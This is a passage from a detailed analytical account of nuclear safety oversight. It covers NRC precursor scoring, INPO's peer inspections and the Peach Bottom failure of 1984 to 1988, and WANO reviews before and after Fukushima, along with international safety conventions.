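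The 21 significant precursors since Three Mile Island add up to about 0.11, and the most recent was at Davis-Besse in 2002.

### What the programme cannot see

Analysts can score an event using only the accident sequences in the model and any they think to add. For most of the programme's history, the models covered faults that began inside the plant and left out most of the damage that earthquakes, storms, fires and floods could do. The NRC added earthquakes to all of its plant models by the end of 2017 and high winds in 2020. Most of the models still lack fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts estimate those risks separately, using the plant owners' studies, some of which date from the 1990s. A broken pump that matters mainly during a fire could therefore get too low a score.

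NRC researchers have looked for what the models leave out by studying incidents without calculating a score. *Qualitative PRA Insights from Operational Events* (Siu, Gifford and colleagues, 2018) reviewed ten incidents chosen for what risk analysts could learn from them about floods and storms. Unlike a score, such reviews can reveal a sequence that nobody has modelled.

The programme also depends on something having gone wrong. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2010, the generators worked, the panels were dry and the pumps passed their tests. The plant's greatest weakness was the low ground it stood on, so a Japanese version of the programme would have had no event to score. TEPCO's 15.7-metre tsunami estimate would not have counted, because it was a calculation rather than an incident. A regulator can catch such a weakness only by making owners regularly recalculate their hazards and report all the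 results, even those they doubt.

Scores can also understate how serious a brief mistake could have been. In May 2024 an operator at Watts Bar in Tennessee closed the wrong valve while the duplicate system was out for maintenance, leaving the reactor without one of its ways of removing heat. Staff reopened it four minutes later. Inspectors rated the mistake green, which is a reasonable measure of the risk, since very little else was likely to fail in that time. But an operator who makes this mistake could also leave the valve closed for a day, and the calculation doesn't account for that.

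### Warnings look clearer afterwards

The Davis-Besse event is easier to recognize as a warning now that everyone knows about Three Mile Island. Its NRC score, 1 in 1,000, was just high enough for the agency's list of significant precursors. Of the 35 other events on the list from before the accident, 29 scored higher. Eight events from 1977 alone made the list, three of them at Davis-Besse. A manager who had read all eight reports and could follow up only the worst would have chosen the discovery in December that both of Davis-Besse's emergency feedwater pumps were faulty, which scored 3 in 100.

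Perrow is therefore partly right that a warning stands out from hundreds of others only after the accident. No one in 1977 could have predicted from the scores that a stuck relief valve would cause the first American meltdown at a large commercial plant. But the 1977 event was a thousand times above the threshold the NRC uses today, so under the present system an analyst would have studied it in detail and sent the results to the plant's owner. The programme does not need to predict which near miss will turn into an accident, as long as it sends enough of them to people who will fix the problems they find.

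Japanese courts have struggled with the same question about TEPCO's tsunami estimate. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to act on the estimate. A higher court overturned that order in 2025. That year, Japan's supreme court also upheld the acquittal of two of the executives on criminal charges, finding that the estimate had not been reliable enough to make such a tsunami legally foreseeable.

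If the remedy is cheap, a plant owner can act on a much weaker warning than a court would need to blame someone for ignoring it. Dunn's rule would have required only a letter from Babcock & Wilcox to its customers, which would have been worth sending even if most such letters turned out to be unnecessary. A sea wall at Fukushima would have taken years to build, and the doubts about the estimate were a real reason to hesitate. They were a much weaker reason to leave the generators and electrical panels in basements without watertight doors, at a plant that had already lost a generator to flooding in 1991.

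## INPO: how American plant operators inspect one another

In the United States, the job of making plant owners act on warnings belongs partly to the NRC and partly to INPO, the utilities' own institute. INPO sends engineers from other companies to inspect a plant, grades what they find and reports the grades to the heads of all the other utilities. It cannot fine a company or withdraw its licence.

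### Why the utilities agreed to judge one another

Before 1979 the owners of American reactors had little to do with one another. *Hostages of Each Other*, the policy scholar Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the industry after Three Mile Island, quotes officials who remembered each utility behaving like an "island unto itself". Owners learned from the accident that one badly run plant could ruin the business for everybody, which is the situation Rees's title describes. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011), a former utility executive's account, counts 100 new plants cancelled after the accident. Rising costs and weak demand for electricity would have stopped many of them anyway, but no owner could be sure of surviving a second meltdown at somebody else's plant.

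The owners also shared some of the cost of an accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the industry's liability to the public. Each owner buys private liability insurance, and since 1975, if the damage exceeds one plant's insurance, every owner of a large reactor has had to pay part of the rest. In 1979 the most an owner could owe was $5 million per reactor, which was small compared with the price of a plant, so this liability can't have been the main reason for founding INPO. It matters more now, because Congress raised the limit to $63 million in 1988 and adjustments for inflation have since increased it to about $158 million.

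Kemeny's commission told the industry in October 1979 that it must "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities were already planning to do so. John Selby, the head of Consumers Power in Michigan, described their plans in *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, a speech he gave just as the commission's report reached the newspapers. He said that eight senior utility executives had been directing the industry's response since April, and that a steering committee was setting up an institute with a staff of about 200. INPO's *Our history* dates the institute's formal founding to December 1979 and presents it as a response to the commission. The idea came from the industry, though the commission's demand may have helped to win over reluctant companies.

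Selby also told his audience that regulation did less for real safety than the utilities' own efforts. A strict private inspectorate would have helped the industry argue against heavier regulation, so the industry was probably not acting only out of public spirit. Selby expected insurers to make membership a condition of cover, so joining would be voluntary mostly in name. Wallace recalls that some members still challenged INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

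These companies could cooperate more easily than most competitors could. American utilities generally sold electricity in separate territories at state-regulated prices, so a company lost few customers by showing its neighbours how it ran a reactor.

### How an evaluation works

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 disaster. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes an INPO evaluation in detail.

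INPO then had about 400 employees and inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team usually had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came for that one inspection. The short-term inspectors could not be employees of the utility being inspected. Utilities filled about 200 of these short-term places a year, across about 33 inspections, and the people they sent went home knowing in detail how another company did their job.

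Each inspection took five or six weeks. The team spent two weeks studying plant data and then two weeks on site. Inspectors watched operators handle simulated emergencies and, when possible, real start-ups and shutdowns. They also examined maintenance, engineering, and habits common to every department, such as how staff corrected their own mistakes. INPO discouraged checklists because it did not want plants to aim for bare compliance. The team then took a week to write its report, and sometimes another to go through it with INPO's president.

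INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Every November, INPO's president met alone with the chief executives of the 26 utilities that ran reactors and told them every site's grade.

| Grade | Share of sites in 2011 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | INPO congratulated the plant in front of the whole conference |
| 2 | 40–50% | Only the chief executives heard the grade |
| 3 or 4 | 10–15% | For a 4, the chief executive had to explain the result on the spot |
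| 5 | None since the late 1980s | The plant was expected to shut down |

A former head of one utility's reactors compared getting a 1, the top grade, to winning an Academy Award. An executive whose plant had a poor grade usually told the others at the meeting what the company was doing about it. One participant said the meeting got the industry's leaders "focused on the poor performer", and other companies might offer to lend staff. INPO asked every plant for a written plan to fix the problems its inspectors had found, and followed the weaker plants more closely to see whether their plans were working.

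The grades also affected the price of insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an industry-owned mutual insurer, covers damage to the plants and the cost of long outages. It charged plants with high grades less. Its staff could read the grades at INPO's offices but could not take copies. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, but none had ever left.

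Inspections are two years apart, which is long enough for many grades to go out of date before they are replaced. WANO, the international association that works with INPO through a centre in Atlanta, found that nearly a dozen American plants on average had declined within a few years of an evaluation, a large number for an industry with 66 sites. Staff in Atlanta have therefore collected data and reports from the American plants continuously since July 2014.

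INPO has also tried running the visits differently. USA Communications' *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019) describes a trial at a plant in Minnesota. The full team spent one week on site and a second in Atlanta, reviewing material and starting the report. A smaller team then returned to the plant to check the findings.

### Who checks the training

Selby's 1979 plan also gave INPO the job of accrediting the utilities' training programmes, which Kemeny's commission had found seriously inadequate. INPO's staff examine how a plant trains its operators, maintenance workers and engineers. A separate board, which includes members from outside the industry, decides whether to accredit the programme.

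Accreditation began as a private arrangement and later gained legal weight. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue regulations or guidance on training. In 1985 the agency issued a policy statement that left the work largely to INPO, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that a nonbinding statement did not satisfy the law. The NRC's 1993 rule requires each plant to work out what every job involves and train people for it, and the agency generally accepts INPO's accreditation as evidence that a plant has done so. A plant that lost its accreditation would therefore have to answer to the NRC as well as to its peers.

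Scott Morris, a former NRC official, described this to E&E News as a delegation of some of the agency's authority (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). The arrangement lets the NRC use specialists it does not have to employ. But if INPO's standards slipped, the NRC might be slow to notice, because it would be looking at the same certificates.

### Peach Bottom, 1984–1988

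INPO's first serious test as a disciplinarian came at Peach Bottom, south of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, where the Philadelphia Electric Company operated two reactors. INPO's president, Zack Pate, later set out the history in a long letter to the company's board. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline in December 1984. They told the company's leaders that plant managers were unwilling to confront people whose work was poor, partly because they expected head office to overrule them. INPO brought the next evaluation forward to December 1985 and gave Peach Bottom a 5. Pate wrote to the chairman, James Everett, that standards there were "unacceptably low". At the meeting that followed, the company's managers were so defensive that INPO sent Everett a special letter about it.

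In April 1986 Pate went to Philadelphia to see Everett and his chief operating officer privately. Operators at Peach Bottom had mishandled the control rods the month before. Similar events had already happened at other plants, and the company had not taught its operators about them.

The NRC had also found problems. In June 1985 one of its inspectors saw an operator at the controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator denied being asleep and said he had been pretending, to fool the inspector, according to an NRC briefing filed with Gutierrez (1987), *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*. A year later the agency proposed a $200,000 fine for a series of operators' errors. INPO inspected again in October 1986, found some improvement and raised the grade to 4. In November the NRC's chairman met Everett to express concern.

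Neither organisation knew how bad things were. Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to join the shifts and make the operators more professional. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, with no result, and then told the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. The company's investigators heard allegations that nearly every control-room operator had slept or been inattentive on duty in the preceding months. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

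Everett asked INPO to assemble a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. But in August the company sent the NRC a recovery plan that the panel had not properly reviewed. The plan blamed poor leadership at the plant and faulted head office mainly for being slow to recognise the problems. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency's staff refused to go further with the plan because the company had not dealt with its inability to find its own faults or shown how the proposed remedies would address the causes.

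Pate had reached a similar view. He told a committee of the company's directors in August that its approach to running reactors had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. In September INPO inspected the plant again and returned its rating to 5. When the inspectors presented their findings in October, Everett asked why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

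Pate wrote to the board on 11 January 1988. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but mainly blamed the company's leaders. Operators and plant managers had lost their positions, while nobody at head office appeared to have been held to account. He also asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC.

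Austin told the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to TMIA, a campaign group. The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) records that in March the company appointed a new president and announced that Everett would retire after its annual meeting in April. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million, the agency's largest fine up to then. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the company would not contest it. By March 1989 the company had new managers at every level from the shifts to the chief executive, about half of them from outside, according to a memo filed with Stello (1988), *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*. The plant had permission to run again by June.

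Documents from the time show that INPO identified weak management at the company running Peach Bottom 27 months before the shutdown, and complained about it repeatedly. Yet the plant kept running even after INPO gave it the lowest possible grade, and stopped only when contract engineers went to the NRC. *Changing Business as Usual* gives INPO more credit than these documents support. It presents Peach Bottom as the case that established INPO's power, and says INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the shutdown.

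INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. The company was losing money and needed the NRC's permission to restart, so it could not risk its peers telling the agency that its plans were inadequate. But the NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1988) concluded that the company had responded fully only after prodding from the agency and other outside organisations. Peach Bottom shows that INPO could help to remove a member's leaders, but only when a regulator could keep the plant closed.

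The two bodies also disagreed about the remedy. The NRC wanted more independent checks on the plant's staff. Pate thought the company was planning too many, and that they would weaken the managers who ought to be responsible. He pointed out that the General Electric engineers had been such a check, and that the operators had resented them and probably behaved worse as a result. He may have been right about the resentment, but those engineers also finally exposed the problem.

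### Secrecy, money and the regulator

People who live near a nuclear plant cannot find out its INPO grade. INPO gives a plant's results only to utility chief executives and the site's managers, and removes the site's name before sharing lessons with other plants. It meets the NRC four times a year and tells the agency if it finds serious problems at a plant. A campaign group sued to see safety reports that INPO had given the NRC in confidence, but in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the agency to withhold them.

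Defenders of the secrecy argue that engineers speak more frankly to colleagues than to the public, and that companies would hand over less if they expected it to be published. This is plausible, and the defensiveness at Peach Bottom suggests that even private criticism was hard to take. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing whether the grades are a good guide to safety. With access to decades of grades, researchers could compare them with the NRC's list of precursors and see whether the badly graded plants went on to have more precursors. Pate's letter is available only because the company passed it to the NRC, which released it in 1989 after a freedom of information request.

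The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has objected that INPO depends on the companies it inspects and has not always inspected them rigorously enough. Utilities pay for INPO according to how many reactors they own, and their chief executives make up most of its board. Its budget in 2010 was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor. But this money lets INPO match the industry's salaries and hire people who are qualified to run a plant, which government inspectorates often struggle to do.

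The members also want strict inspections because any of them could suffer from another's accident. Safety measures can save them money too. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. These incentives work well against a single bad plant, but they are weaker when a safety improvement would cost every member a great deal, because nobody in the closed meetings gains by demanding it. Inspectors from other plants may also overlook a mistake that their own companies make. Before Three Mile Island, most of them would have seen nothing wrong with training operators to worry more about overfilling the pressurizer than about the reactor losing its cooling water.

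The need for a regulator is harder to dispute. *Changing Business as Usual* describes how utilities that had opposed regulation of coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations, relied on a voluntary plan from their own trade group, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also runs reactors and belongs to INPO. The authority therefore took part in two schemes of self-regulation, and the one that failed had no strong regulator backing it. Coal ash differs from nuclear power in other ways, including how much the public fears it, but the comparison is consistent with what happened at Peach Bottom.

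The NRC has come to depend on INPO in return. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) describes how the agency commissioned research in 1982 on how to judge a plant's management. The agency wanted measurements that correlated with safety, but these were hard to find, and the industry resisted inspections of how it managed its staff. In the mid-1980s the agency left the subject to INPO, at the same time as management at Peach Bottom was deteriorating. The two organisations now work so closely that they jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's official submission under the international nuclear safety treaty.

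The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has defended plans to inspect plants less often partly by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is so strong. That reasoning is risky. Members take INPO seriously partly because the NRC may act if they don't, so INPO could lose some of its influence if the NRC pulled back because INPO was doing well.

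### Newcomers in 2026

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. Dozens of other companies now want to build reactors, and many have never built one. Nine are in a Department of Energy pilot programme for new designs, under which the department can authorise test reactors without an NRC licence. In April 2026 Camacho found that only one of the nine, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

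Oklo hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy did not commit to joining but left the possibility open. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to Aalo, said it was too early to commit to INPO's system because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. He added that adapting the system to those reactors would need careful thought. Morris said more bluntly that new companies need to make money and question any expense that does not help, and that, unlike the utilities, they haven't seen INPO make their plants more reliable. Some were also years away from running a plant, so INPO had little to inspect.

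These reasons for delay are reasonable but getting weaker. POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) reported in November that five reactor designs had achieved a chain reaction since June. INPO has also had more success than the one-in-nine figure suggests. In April, its supplier programme had 11 companies, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more.

One of the 11 was TerraPower, which is building a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. In July it became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO as an operating member, as Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reported. Although its reactor is unusual, TerraPower is in a fairly conventional position. It has an NRC construction permit, plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028 and will need trained staff to run a large power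 plant. Its decision is therefore a poor guide to what the makers of much smaller reactors will do.

A startup has less to lose from an accident than a utility does. If the startup's only reactor fails, its investors may lose their investment, while companies with 20 reactors could face public pressure to close plants worth many billions of dollars. Place told Nuclear News in January that a serious event at any plant, including a newcomer's, would create difficulties for the entire industry. The Price-Anderson Act makes the imbalance worse because reactors below 100 megawatts of electricity, which include many of the new designs, do not pay into the shared fund.

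Startups also compete with one another for customers and investors, so they have more reason than the old utilities to keep their methods secret. And INPO may struggle to find peers to inspect them. An engineer who has spent 20 years at a water-cooled plant can judge how a crew follows procedures, but may know little about how a molten-salt reactor is likely to fail.

The startups can fairly reply that a very small reactor contains much less radioactive material, and that a team of 20 inspectors might outnumber its staff. Lighter inspections would make sense for such plants. But an accident at one could still do considerable harm to the rest of the industry. The accident at Three Mile Island released very little radioactivity, yet it led the utilities to found INPO.

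INPO has invited the newcomers to join a committee that advises it on how to adapt. Insurers may be more persuasive, since they already consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Utilities had the same incentive in 1979, but they were also responding to the recent accident at Three Mile Island.

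## WANO and international peer review after Chernobyl

Chernobyl hurt companies whose reactors had almost nothing in common with the one that exploded. Italy had no RBMKs, but its voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and the country closed its plants. Reactor owners around the world now had a reason to care about one another's plants, as American utilities had after Three Mile Island. They formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) and, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*, modelled many of its programmes on INPO's. Unlike INPO, WANO works in more than 30 countries, which have no common regulator, insurer or language.

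### From Moscow in 1989 to every plant in 2009

Utility executives met in Paris in October 1987 and appointed a committee to plan WANO, chaired by Lord Marshall, the head of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board. According to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International, WANO's charter committed each member to supply information about its own plants as well as receive it from others. That was a big change for the Soviet Union, which had kept the cause of the 1975 Leningrad accident from the staff at Chernobyl.

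Operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow on 15 May 1989 to sign WANO's charter. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* reported that nearly all of the about 150 organisations running nuclear plants attended, and that they came from 31 countries. Marshall told them it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us".

Regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo do most of WANO's work, including reviews of their members' plants, and a London office coordinates the centres. Politics and reactor design have influenced which centre a company joins. Ukraine's plants, all of Soviet design, belonged to the Moscow centre from the start. In March 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, WANO's board transferred them to the Paris centre, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris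 Center* (2022). The closed Chernobyl plant joined them in July, according to Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022).

Grouping similar plants gives them reviewers who know the design, but those reviewers may overlook the same problems as the plants' owners. The Moscow and Paris centres first reviewed a plant together in 2017, at Rovno in Ukraine (World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*).

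WANO began by circulating reports of events and added inspections later. The first peer review took place in February 1992 at the Paks plant in Hungary, and WANO made the reviews a regular programme the next year. It reviewed a plant only if the operator asked. Even so, by the end of 2009 it had reviewed every commercial nuclear plant in operation, many of them more than once, according to World Nuclear News' *Safety milestone for WANO*. Persuading every operator was an achievement because WANO had no legal powers, though it took 23 years from the Chernobyl accident. At the time, WANO aimed to review each reactor once every six years.

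### How a review compares with INPO's

A team of specialists from other companies spends about two weeks at the plant, watching people work in every department. They compare what they see with WANO's standards, which describe the best practice anywhere. Chigusa (2023), in *WANO and the Commercial Nuclear Industry*, writes that even the strongest plants fall short of these standards in places. The team then writes a confidential report on the plant's strengths and what it should improve. Since Fukushima, WANO has also given the company's chief executive a numerical rating of the plant compared with the rest of the industry.

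| | INPO | WANO |
|---|---|---|
| Time between full reviews | About two years | Four years; six before Fukushima |
| Who learns the rating | The heads of all the American nuclear utilities | The chief executive of the company concerned |
| What a weak plant can expect | Questions from other chief executives, closer follow-up and offers of staff | More contact with WANO and more help |
| Insurance | Better grades mean lower premiums | No worldwide equivalent |
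| Regulator | INPO tells the NRC about serious problems | No formal relationship at the global level |

INPO's grades motivate executives largely through embarrassment, because an executive with a bad grade has to face his or her peers. In EPRI Journal's *Advancing Safety in a Growing, Interconnected Fleet* (2017), Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, said that he would like nuclear executives to discuss their ratings with each other. So six years after Fukushima, WANO still lacked the kind of peer pressure that INPO had.

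After a serious event, WANO can issue recommendations that every member must carry out, and its reviewers check whether plants have done so. But it cannot fine a company or close a plant, and expelling a member would cut off help to a plant that probably needed it. It responds to poor performance mainly with more support. According to WANO's guide to services, staff categorize each plant by performance and adjust the level of help to match.

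WANO has more influence over reactors that have not yet started. A team visits two or three months before workers load the first fuel and watches the new operators handle simulated accidents. Prozesky said that WANO requires the owner to fix any shortcomings before loading fuel or starting the reactor. An owner with a new plant and an inexperienced crew has good reason to comply, but the national regulator grants the legal permission to start, and it may never see WANO's report.

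### What reviewers had examined at Fukushima Daiichi

WANO had reviewed Fukushima Daiichi twice before the tsunami. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) lists the outside reviews of the company's three nuclear plants and its head office, not counting follow-up visits. In the table, JANTI is the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute, an industry body.

| | WANO | JANTI | IAEA |
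|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fukushima Daini | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Head office | 1 | – | – |

The reviewers mostly recommended improvements in operations, maintenance and radiation control. TEPCO responded to each item, but usually only the department concerned learned from it. Employees found the follow-up inspections a burden on their normal work and seemed to put more effort into avoiding criticism than into learning from it. TEPCO's internal audit department did not examine the plant's design or its preparations for a severe accident.

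WANO's reviewers had not been expected to find the plant's main weakness. Prozesky told Nuclear Engineering International in 2016 that WANO's scope had not included a plant's design basis, the set of faults and natural hazards the plant must by law withstand. Laurent Stricker, WANO's chairman in 2011, admitted soon after the accident that the industry had been overconfident. He said WANO had applied the lessons of earlier accidents to how people ran reactors, but not yet to reactor design (Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011)).

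This limit was understandable. The reviewers ran plants, and few could have judged a tsunami calculation. National regulators had already approved the designs. Owners could also improve training and maintenance fairly cheaply, while moving generators or building a sea wall cost far more, so an association that depended on invitations had little to gain by asking for such changes. But it meant that a plant could do well in a WANO review even if its generators were in a basement that a tsunami could flood.

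Information exchange had worked better than the reviews. Carnegie Endowment (2012) points out that Japanese operators knew about the flood at Blayais and that European countries had strengthened their plants after it. TEPCO could have done the same, but nobody in WANO was responsible for asking why it hadn't.

Vladimir Asmolov, a Russian nuclear executive who was WANO's president from 2011 to 2013, was less willing to excuse the Japanese. He said that WANO and IAEA missions had identified weaknesses in Japan's system over the years and that the Japanese had not acted on them. His examples included the regulator's lack of technical competence and its position inside the industry ministry. Outsiders cannot check how much of this was in WANO's reports, because the reports are secret. TEPCO's summary suggests that the findings at its own plants mostly concerned more routine matters.

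### The reforms of October 2011

After Fukushima, WANO appointed a commission of 14 senior executives, and on 25 October 2011 WANO's members met in Shenzhen, China, and unanimously approved the commission's proposals. World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO* quotes the association's view that the accident "was not a failure of WANO", although it had exposed gaps in emergency preparedness, severe accident management, fuel storage and, to some extent, design. WANO had done what its members asked, so the claim that it did not fail is defensible if it refers only to the reviewers, but harder to defend for the association as a whole. Emergency preparedness is plainly part of running a plant, and the difficulty of judging designs does not explain its absence from the reviews.

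Most of the changes that members approved have since happened:

- WANO now reviews each plant every four years, and a smaller team returns after two years to see whether the plant has fixed the problems. Nuclear Engineering International counted 500 reviews from 1992 to 2013, or about 24 a year. The total passed 1,000 by early 2026, which means that the pace has risen to about 40 a year.
- It also reviews company headquarters, to see how decisions there affect safety at the plants. Every member had had at least one such review by 2018, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), and they now take place every six years.
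- Reviewers examine emergency preparedness and plans for severe accidents.
- WANO planned to increase its staff from 170 in 2011 to nearly 400 in 2014. The London office gained more authority over the regional centres, because some people in the industry had complained that the quality of WANO's work varied between regions.

The headquarters reviews address a real weakness at TEPCO, where senior managers had decided to wait for more research on the tsunami. But a review won't necessarily find such a decision, since TEPCO's head office had already undergone one before the accident. Regaldo (2013), in *Nuclear Safety & Reliability through International Cooperation*, told an IAEA conference that WANO planned another for autumn 2013, which would include the company's safety culture.

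Design was the hardest subject to add. In 2013 WANO was still deciding which aspects to evaluate. It settled on design-informed reviews, in which the team considers how a plant manages its design basis but does not recommend or require changes to the design. Asked whether the new system would have caught the problems at Fukushima, Prozesky said only that WANO would have a better chance. That seems right, since a team today could ask TEPCO's managers what they had done about the 15.7-metre estimate and criticise them for delay, but could not tell them to move the generators.

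### Quarterly monitoring

A plant can deteriorate a good deal in the four years between reviews. *Global Nuclear Safety Group WANO Rolls Out New Service* (Dalton, 2025) reported in March 2025 that members had told WANO they wanted to hear from it more often. By then WANO had built a monitoring system and was collecting data for it. The system covered more than 400 reactors by the end of 2025, according to *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends* (Dalton, 2026). American plants had been under similar monitoring since 2014.

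WANO collects about 60 indicators from each plant every quarter, such as whether the backlog of maintenance jobs is growing. It chose them by searching 35 years of review reports, partly with machine learning, for signs that preceded serious problems. WANO's staff use the results to decide which plants need a visit or extra help, and the full reviews continue.

This should help with the kind of slow decline that INPO saw at Peach Bottom, but it would probably do less to reveal another Fukushima. World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative* lists the seven areas covered: organisational effectiveness, operations, operational focus, engineering, equipment reliability, maintenance and work management. A plant on low ground can score well in all of them. Software trained on old reviews can find only the kinds of problem that reviewers wrote about, which for most of those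 35 years did not include floods.

### What governments have promised one another

Governments have their own agreements, some of them legally binding. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about Chernobyl for more than two days, until after radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant. Within five months of the accident, countries negotiated two conventions through the IAEA, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on providing assistance. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994 and covered the safety of the plants themselves.

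| Agreement | What it asks of governments | Binding on its members? |
|---|---|---|
| Notification convention, 1986 | Promptly tell the IAEA and any country at risk about an accident that may spread harmful radioactivity across a border | Yes |
| Assistance convention, 1986 | Reply promptly to a request for help | Yes, but a country may decline to help |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | Separate the regulator from bodies that promote nuclear power, make reasonably practicable improvements to old plants, and report to the other members every three years | Yes, but without penalties |
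| Vienna Declaration, 2015 | Design new plants to prevent accidents and to avoid large or early releases if one happens; use the same aim to guide improvements at old plants | No |
| IAEA review missions | Invite experts to examine a plant or a regulator, then act on their advice | No |

Japan's experience shows that a binding duty can achieve little without enforcement. Japan joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety in the 1990s, promising an effective separation between regulating and promoting nuclear power, but in 2011 its regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted it. Other governments could raise this at the convention's meetings every three years, but they could do nothing if Japan disagreed.

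Members of the convention nonetheless think well of these meetings. In a survey by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, 13 of 32 respondents said the process was very effective at getting countries to describe and acknowledge their problems, and 17 said it was somewhat effective. None called it ineffective. But the respondents were judging a process they took part in, and countries can acknowledge problems without fixing them.

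IAEA missions are much more detailed than these meetings, but they too depend on cooperation. An IAEA team reviewed only part of the Japanese regulator's work in 2007, and Japan had not requested the usual follow-up by the time of the Fukushima accident. Insurance Journal (2016) reports that Japan largely ignored an IAEA review that had found its inspection system inadequate.

After Fukushima, Amano, the IAEA's director general, proposed that international experts check one reactor in ten over three years. Many governments did not want mandatory inspections. The action plan they endorsed in September 2011 covered 12 areas, including more use of peer reviews (IAEA), but let each country decide whether to invite reviewers.

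Switzerland then proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required new plants to prevent long-term contamination of the land around them, and existing plants to move towards that standard where possible. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in February 2015 the members instead adopted the Vienna Declaration, which keeps much of the proposal's aim but creates no new legal duty. Members still struggle to follow up on reviews. A report by Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, lists the timely handling of findings from peer review missions among the challenges they share.

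### Japan's own institute

Japanese companies had tried to police themselves before 2011. After a 1999 accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers, 36 companies formed a network to review one another's sites. In 2005, after TEPCO's falsified inspection records had damaged public trust, the industry set up JANTI, which took over the network. JANTI reviewed Fukushima Daiichi twice, but its reviews did no more than WANO's to improve the plant's flood defences.

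The industry started again in November 2012 with the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, or JANSI. In a presentation the following April, JANSI (2013) asked whether Japanese companies had ever done more for safety than the rules required. The institute had about 140 staff and copied several features of INPO:

- Its chairman alone approves its technical judgements, so that the operators who belong to it cannot soften them.
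- The chairman presents recommendations directly to the heads of the operating companies, who meet about four times a year. JANSI openly describes these meetings as a form of peer pressure.
- A review team spends about two weeks at a plant and returns two years later. Between reviews, a senior representative assigned to the plant visits regularly.

JANSI also went beyond the old emphasis on daily operation. Its first priority was to compare Japan's measures against severe accidents with those in Western countries and recommend ways to close the gaps. Such a comparison could have been very useful to TEPCO after Blayais.

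These rules give JANSI more formal independence than JANTI seems to have had in practice, but the institute still has a conflict of interest because it serves the companies it judges. JANSI began work when only two of Japan's reactors were running, so for several years its reviewers had few operating plants to observe.

### Does secrecy make the reviews better?

WANO still keeps its reviews strictly confidential, as World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026) noted. Jacques Regaldo, WANO's chairman in 2013, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that people speak differently when they know their words will be public, and INPO's supporters make a similar argument. Prozesky added that WANO looks for shortfalls from excellence, while national regulators make sure that plants meet the minimum standards. On this view, the public does not need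 to see how a safe plant could improve.

Asmolov disagreed and in 2012 called for WANO to publish its reviews. Regaldo ruled this out for the foreseeable future. He also declined to share the results of a review of WANO's own offices, although no plant's staff had anything to lose from their release.

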